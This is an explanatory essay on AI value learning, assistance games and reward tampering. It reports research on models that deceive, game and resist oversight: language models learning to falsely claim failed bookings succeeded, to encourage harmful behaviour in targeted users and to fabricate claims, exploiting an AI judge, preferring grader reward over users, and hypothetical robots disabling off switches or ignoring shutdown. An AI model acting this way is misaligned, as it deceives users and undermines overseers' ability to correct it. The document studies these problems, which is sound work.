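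The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is honest. That agreement depends on giving the candidates the right prior probabilities, which Everitt and Hutter worked out in the experiment from two states where they knew the sensor was honest. They don't say how closely the forecasts must agree, or what to do if no prior fits. The candidates may also include a utility function that assigns each state whatever reward the sensor shows there. This function fits every reward, honest or faked, so evidence can never rule it out. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have too little prior probability to matter.

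### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg study agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is the easier goal. It is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say.

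Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and his co-authors call such a process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change the result it expects. The child will ask the mother even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

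Now suppose that the parents always agree, but the child does not know what they will say. Asking either parent reveals an answer that was already settled. This learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the state of the world fixes how probable each goal is, and the agent can only find out which world it is in.

If instead each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. The process is therefore unriggable. The child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the goal.

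An uninfluenceable process satisfies the conditions that Dewey's footnote depends on, while an unriggable one satisfies only the footnote's conclusion, that the agent cannot shift the expected result. An agent can still abuse an unriggable process. Armstrong and his co-authors imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and whose goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that changes its goal to a win for the other side. Whether or not it presses the switch, its goal has an even chance of being a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the program presses the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

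The paper proves that every unriggable process has the same expected result as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. Replacing one with the other can still be harmful, because the uninfluenceable process may be learning strange mixtures of the original goals.

Armstrong and his co-authors then trained simple agents on a small grid, with money to the north of the starting square and a stethoscope to the south. The money was worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward. The father stood one square away and the mother two squares away in the opposite direction. The experimenters counted the mother's answer as correct. An agent that had asked neither parent gave each goal a probability of one half.

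| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its score | Its true score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then acts on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

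In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to her anyway, because its learning rule counts only answers the agent has heard. In the second, it avoids asking for the same reason as the agent in Cake or Death. Until it hears "doctor", it can count half the value of the money. In the third, it saves two moves by asking the nearer parent, but gets the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree.

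### The counterfactual remedy

The agent in the last column pursues the goal that the learning process *would* have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default plan, which here was to go straight to the mother. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and his co-authors explain it with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in the envelope an hour from now can write an easy goal itself. If it is told to pursue the goal that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope, but its note is no evidence of what that person would have written.

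*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares this remedy with building an agent on a joint prior, as Dewey's footnote requires. For the joint prior, the designer must still supply a rule of evidence, which here specifies how likely people are to give each piece of feedback under each possible goal. A rule that assumes people choose roughly rationally will not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. A counterfactual agent avoids this problem, because it can learn how people respond to what it does and then predict how they would have responded to the default plan. The prediction is reliable only if people respond by the same rules in both cases.

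Both designs still give the agent an incentive to gather information, which it might do by interrogating people against their will. Both can also lead it to ignore a genuine correction. An agent with a mistaken rule of evidence may dismiss the correction as uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may disregard it because nobody would have made it under the default plan.

*Pitfalls* also warns that a learning process which people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable", because the agent can use its behaviour to influence whether people step in and what they change. Designers therefore have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This is awkward for Shah's recommendation to build systems that people keep correcting. Designers who are unsure of their rule of evidence have good reason to want to change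 it later, but leaving it open to change gives the agent something to manipulate. *Pitfalls* suggests looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to modify, but does not supply one.

These remedies also assume there is a fact about what people want, or would have wanted, that the agent cannot change. A user who drinks only the robot's tea for a year may come to prefer it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that such changes are natural and proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The baseline resembles the counterfactual agent's default plan. Somebody has to choose it too, and the right choice depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

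### Language models that learned to influence their feedback

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current training methods may reward language models for manipulating users. In the experiments below, training reinforced whatever earned good feedback, so the models were not value learners in Dewey's sense. The results are still relevant because Everitt and Hutter showed that a value learner that takes every reward at face value has the same incentives as a reward maximizer.

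Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2 percent of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, but the model learned to recognize these users from information it had about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

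The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models. The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what a model learns if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do.

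Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the model shifted the belief of another model playing a juror. When the juror began with a 10 percent belief in conviction, the smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the number of claims it made up rose from about one per trial to more than six. The fabrication is the notable result, because the models had been asked only to persuade. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from made-up claims. Not all the fabrication was deliberate deceit, since the models also became worse during training at recognizing made-up claims as false. Combining guidance on acceptable tactics,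 honest examples and a penalty for misconduct gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

A model can also learn to exploit an AI evaluator. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's verdicts learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With debate training, the judge's performance remained stable and the model's accuracy stayed at its peak instead of declining.

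## Assistance games and the training methods in use

In Dewey's formula, people are part of the environment that sends the agent its observations. An assistance game makes the person a second player. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but at the start only the human knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine with human values. Their co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, became a leading advocate of the approach.

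### How the game works

A parameter θ stands for what the human wants. Chance draws θ and the starting state s before play begins, and only the human sees θ. At each step the human takes an action x, the robot takes an action y, and both receive the reward R(s, x, y; θ). Let π(x | s, θ) be the probability that a human who wants θ does x in state s. The robot then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

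P(θ | s, x) ∝ P(θ) × π(x | s, θ)

The assistance game supplies the rule of evidence that Dewey left to the designer. It also satisfies the conditions behind Dewey's footnote, because the robot's beliefs come from one joint prior and nothing it does can change θ. But the designer now has to provide π, a model of how people act on their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone cannot determine π.

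Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if the robot were not there, which can be a poor way to teach it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of office supplies: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. A person ignoring the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that the person prefers paperclips and would make 90, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The shared reward therefore gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though neither teaching nor learning is an explicit goal.

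A robot that only watches a user may also stay unsure of the user's goal in cases where teaching would settle it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that even a perfectly rational choice may not reveal the goal behind it, if the same choice would also be best for a different goal. A user who likes only tea will make tea, but a user who likes tea and coffee equally may make it too. If the robot thinks beforehand that these two kinds of user are equally likely, and the second kind picks at random, seeing the user make tea raises the probability of "only tea" from one half to two thirds.

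In an assistance game, learning and acting are a single problem. A system that learns a reward function first and optimizes it afterwards has to choose its questions before it knows which answers will matter. In an assistance game, the household robot could boil the water first, since both drinks need it, and ask later which drink to make. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and others, 2020) makes a general case for combining the two. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper with showing that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does.

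### The off-switch argument

Russell's case for assistance games rests largely on how uncertainty changes a machine's incentives. A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal while switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

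Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth 4 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −6. The human knows which value is right and judges the action correctly.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 4 | If the action is worth −6 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the action and wait | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

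Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a rational human to decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains if it thinks its action could be either good or bad. Like Good's theorem about free evidence, the result depends on the human's decision carrying information. If a coin toss controlled the switch, waiting would be worth the average of acting and being off, which is never more than the better of the two.

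But people make mistakes. Suppose the robot is sure that its action is worth 4, and the human wrongly stops good actions 10 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot acts at once. If the human also lets through 10 percent of bad actions, the uncertain robot in the table still waits, with an expected value of 1.92. It would stop waiting if it became more than about 93 percent sure that the action was good.

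Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that uses a human's messages to estimate what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

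### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that this uncertainty may not last. A capable machine could learn all it can from people and then have no further reason to defer. It could also foresee this and resist shutdown now to finish learning and act on the result. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people tell it that they know something it needs to know, it asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, then kills them and makes the paperclips.

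People would have little reason to stop a machine that had learned the right values, so the dispute is about one that learns everything it can and still ends up wrong. In an exchange published by the blog, Russell replied that this could happen only if the machine's prior gave the truth zero probability. With a sensible prior, the machine would act cautiously and ask permission while it could still learn more. Russell added that even a prior that ruled out the true utility function might include one that, when maximized, gave people at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, in which case they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

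Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He also expected any learning rule that people can now write down to settle on values far from human ones. Russell thought it unfair to say that learning values only moves the problem up a level, since writing an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is progress towards a machine nobody needs to stop, but not towards one that people could stop.

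Russell's figure of 99.9 percent assumes a good result, which is the point in dispute. Cross and colleagues showed that a utility function can agree with people about almost every outcome and still lead a powerful optimizer to the worst one. Yudkowsky did not prove in the exchange that every available rule would fail so badly.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already described a case in which a small programming error removes the robot's incentive to defer. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability. In 10 percent of cases the robot's reward function has a reversed sign, and the robot does not consider that possibility. The faulty robot values the action at 2 or 54, so nothing it learns about the human's wishes can deter it, and it ignores an order to shut down. It therefore takes the harmful action in 5 percent of all cases,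 which lowers the expected result by 2.5, more than the 2 that the action can gain at most.

If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid receiving the order if it can get slightly more value that way. The off-switch theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey argues that shutdown should not depend on their being correct, since a shutdown button is there for when the designers got something wrong.

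### Other ways to secure deference

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right. The machine maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, which reward it for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights ensure that success at the task cannot compensate for breaking a safety rule. The deference term is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once. With a weight of 10 on this term, and ignoring the other three terms, the robot that was sure of gaining 4 would score 10 + 3.6 = 13.6 by waiting and −10 + 4 = −6 by acting.

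This robot defers no matter how sure it is or how often the human errs, so it would also obey the toddler. Nayebi shows that deference and good results are logically independent. The proof that people benefit assumes an overseer who switches the robot off whenever that is the better choice. Nayebi also bounds the chance of failure when the robot has learned the five terms imperfectly. For a single decision, the bound requires the learned utility to be close to the intended one for every possible history, which designers would find hard to check.

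Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, leave a trained system unchanged and add a layer of control around it. At each step the AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks. The designer sets penalties so that each player's gains from changing its own behaviour follow one shared measure. If asking also reduces the AI's payoff in a suitable way, then whenever the AI gains by acting alone, the human does not lose.

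In one test, the original system took a shortcut through lava on a grid. The human knew nothing about the goal and could only substitute a random move that avoided the lava. Near the lava, the AI learned to ask and the human learned to oversee, and they completed the task without an accident. Overman and Bayati also reduced safety violations in simulated tasks with software tools, using language models in both roles. The human in this game cannot override an AI that does not ask, so safety depends on the designer getting the incentives right.

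### From toy problems to working assistants

Earlier experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about another player's goal is hard to compute. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a simplified version of Minecraft, a human builds a house in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

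AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare plans. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lowered its reward. The best of several modified versions built 7 percent of the house. AssistanceZero built 27 percent and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158.

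Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a second assistant for comparison, using methods closer to those behind language models. It learned to predict how people build, then to imitate an expert human assistant, and it built about 3 percent of the house. In a study, each participant built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the expert human 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

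The study shows that an assistant can handle a vast number of possible goals if they share a structure it can learn. It did not compare this assistant with one trained on human ratings of its moves, which would be hard to collect when most moves are steps across the grid. The study also avoids the disputes about human values, because every goal is a house plan and the value of each block is set in the simulator.

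Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, including Russell, studied what fast algorithms can guarantee when the two players interact repeatedly and have to learn to understand each other. Over many rounds, their algorithms achieve an average reward of at least about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have achieved. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The guarantee holds if the human's wishes change from round to round, but not if they change in response to what the assistant does.

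An assistant based on a language model can express candidate goals in ordinary words. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built one that, on small tasks, comes close to Dewey's formula. A language model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. The assistant simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could act after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble of asking.

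In household planning tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct it afterwards, it often determined that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models sought less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and the weights are a model's own ratings, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people.

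### What laboratories do instead

AI laboratories train their main models differently. In the dominant method, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, a model first learns from a large body of text and then learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes answers that the reward model rates highly more likely. Constitutional AI uses written principles to guide some of this feedback.

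Laboratories also write specifications of how their models should behave. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes Anthropic's specification as more character-based and OpenAI's as more rules-based. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded good conduct in realistic situations. They trained traits including truthfulness and corrigibility (openness to correction), and the improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training.

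Unlike Dewey's design, these training methods do not require a language model to hold a set of candidate utility functions or maximize anything over them. A model may ask questions and accept correction because training reinforced those habits, but the off-switch theorem does not guarantee that it will keep doing so. Laidlaw and colleagues add that rewarding single answers discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

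Astral Codex Ten reports MIRI's complaint that nobody knows how to put moral uncertainty into a system trained this way. Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program, as AlphaZero does. AssistanceZero and the question-asking assistant both use neural networks to supply predictions to a hand-written decision procedure. They show that the combination can work on limited tasks, though the accuracy of the predictions limits the quality of the decisions.

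### Do trained models seek reward?

Dewey's case against reward concerned an agent whose final goal is reward. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent may pursue something else. For example, one agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

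Newer evidence suggests that reward can become more important to a model as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an example in which a user asked a version of a model from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data suggested that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of Python code while users or developers prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed how strongly the model favored the grader's preference over that of users or developers. Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without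 safety training. Later versions favored the grader's preference more. When the documents described conflicts among users, developers and a fictional EU regulation, the differences stayed small.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's behaviour changed little. As a check on the method, Højmark and colleagues tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. It scored 86 points for siding with the grader, compared with 33 for the original model.

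These results support both Turner's argument and part of Dewey's premise. Training a model on reward does not necessarily make reward its goal, but in this run, more training on reward made the model act more as if reward were its goal. The test cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another aim. Dewey's agent plans for all its future reward, whereas Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward only in the current episode of training. A reward-seeker of this kind would have less reason to seize permanent control of the reward signal.

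More varied training may strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a habit suited to one kind helps only on that kind. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough. A toy model cannot show how varied a real language model's training would have to be.

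A reward-seeking model could also do well on safety tests only because it predicts that they reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking for reward-seeking during training rather than after release.
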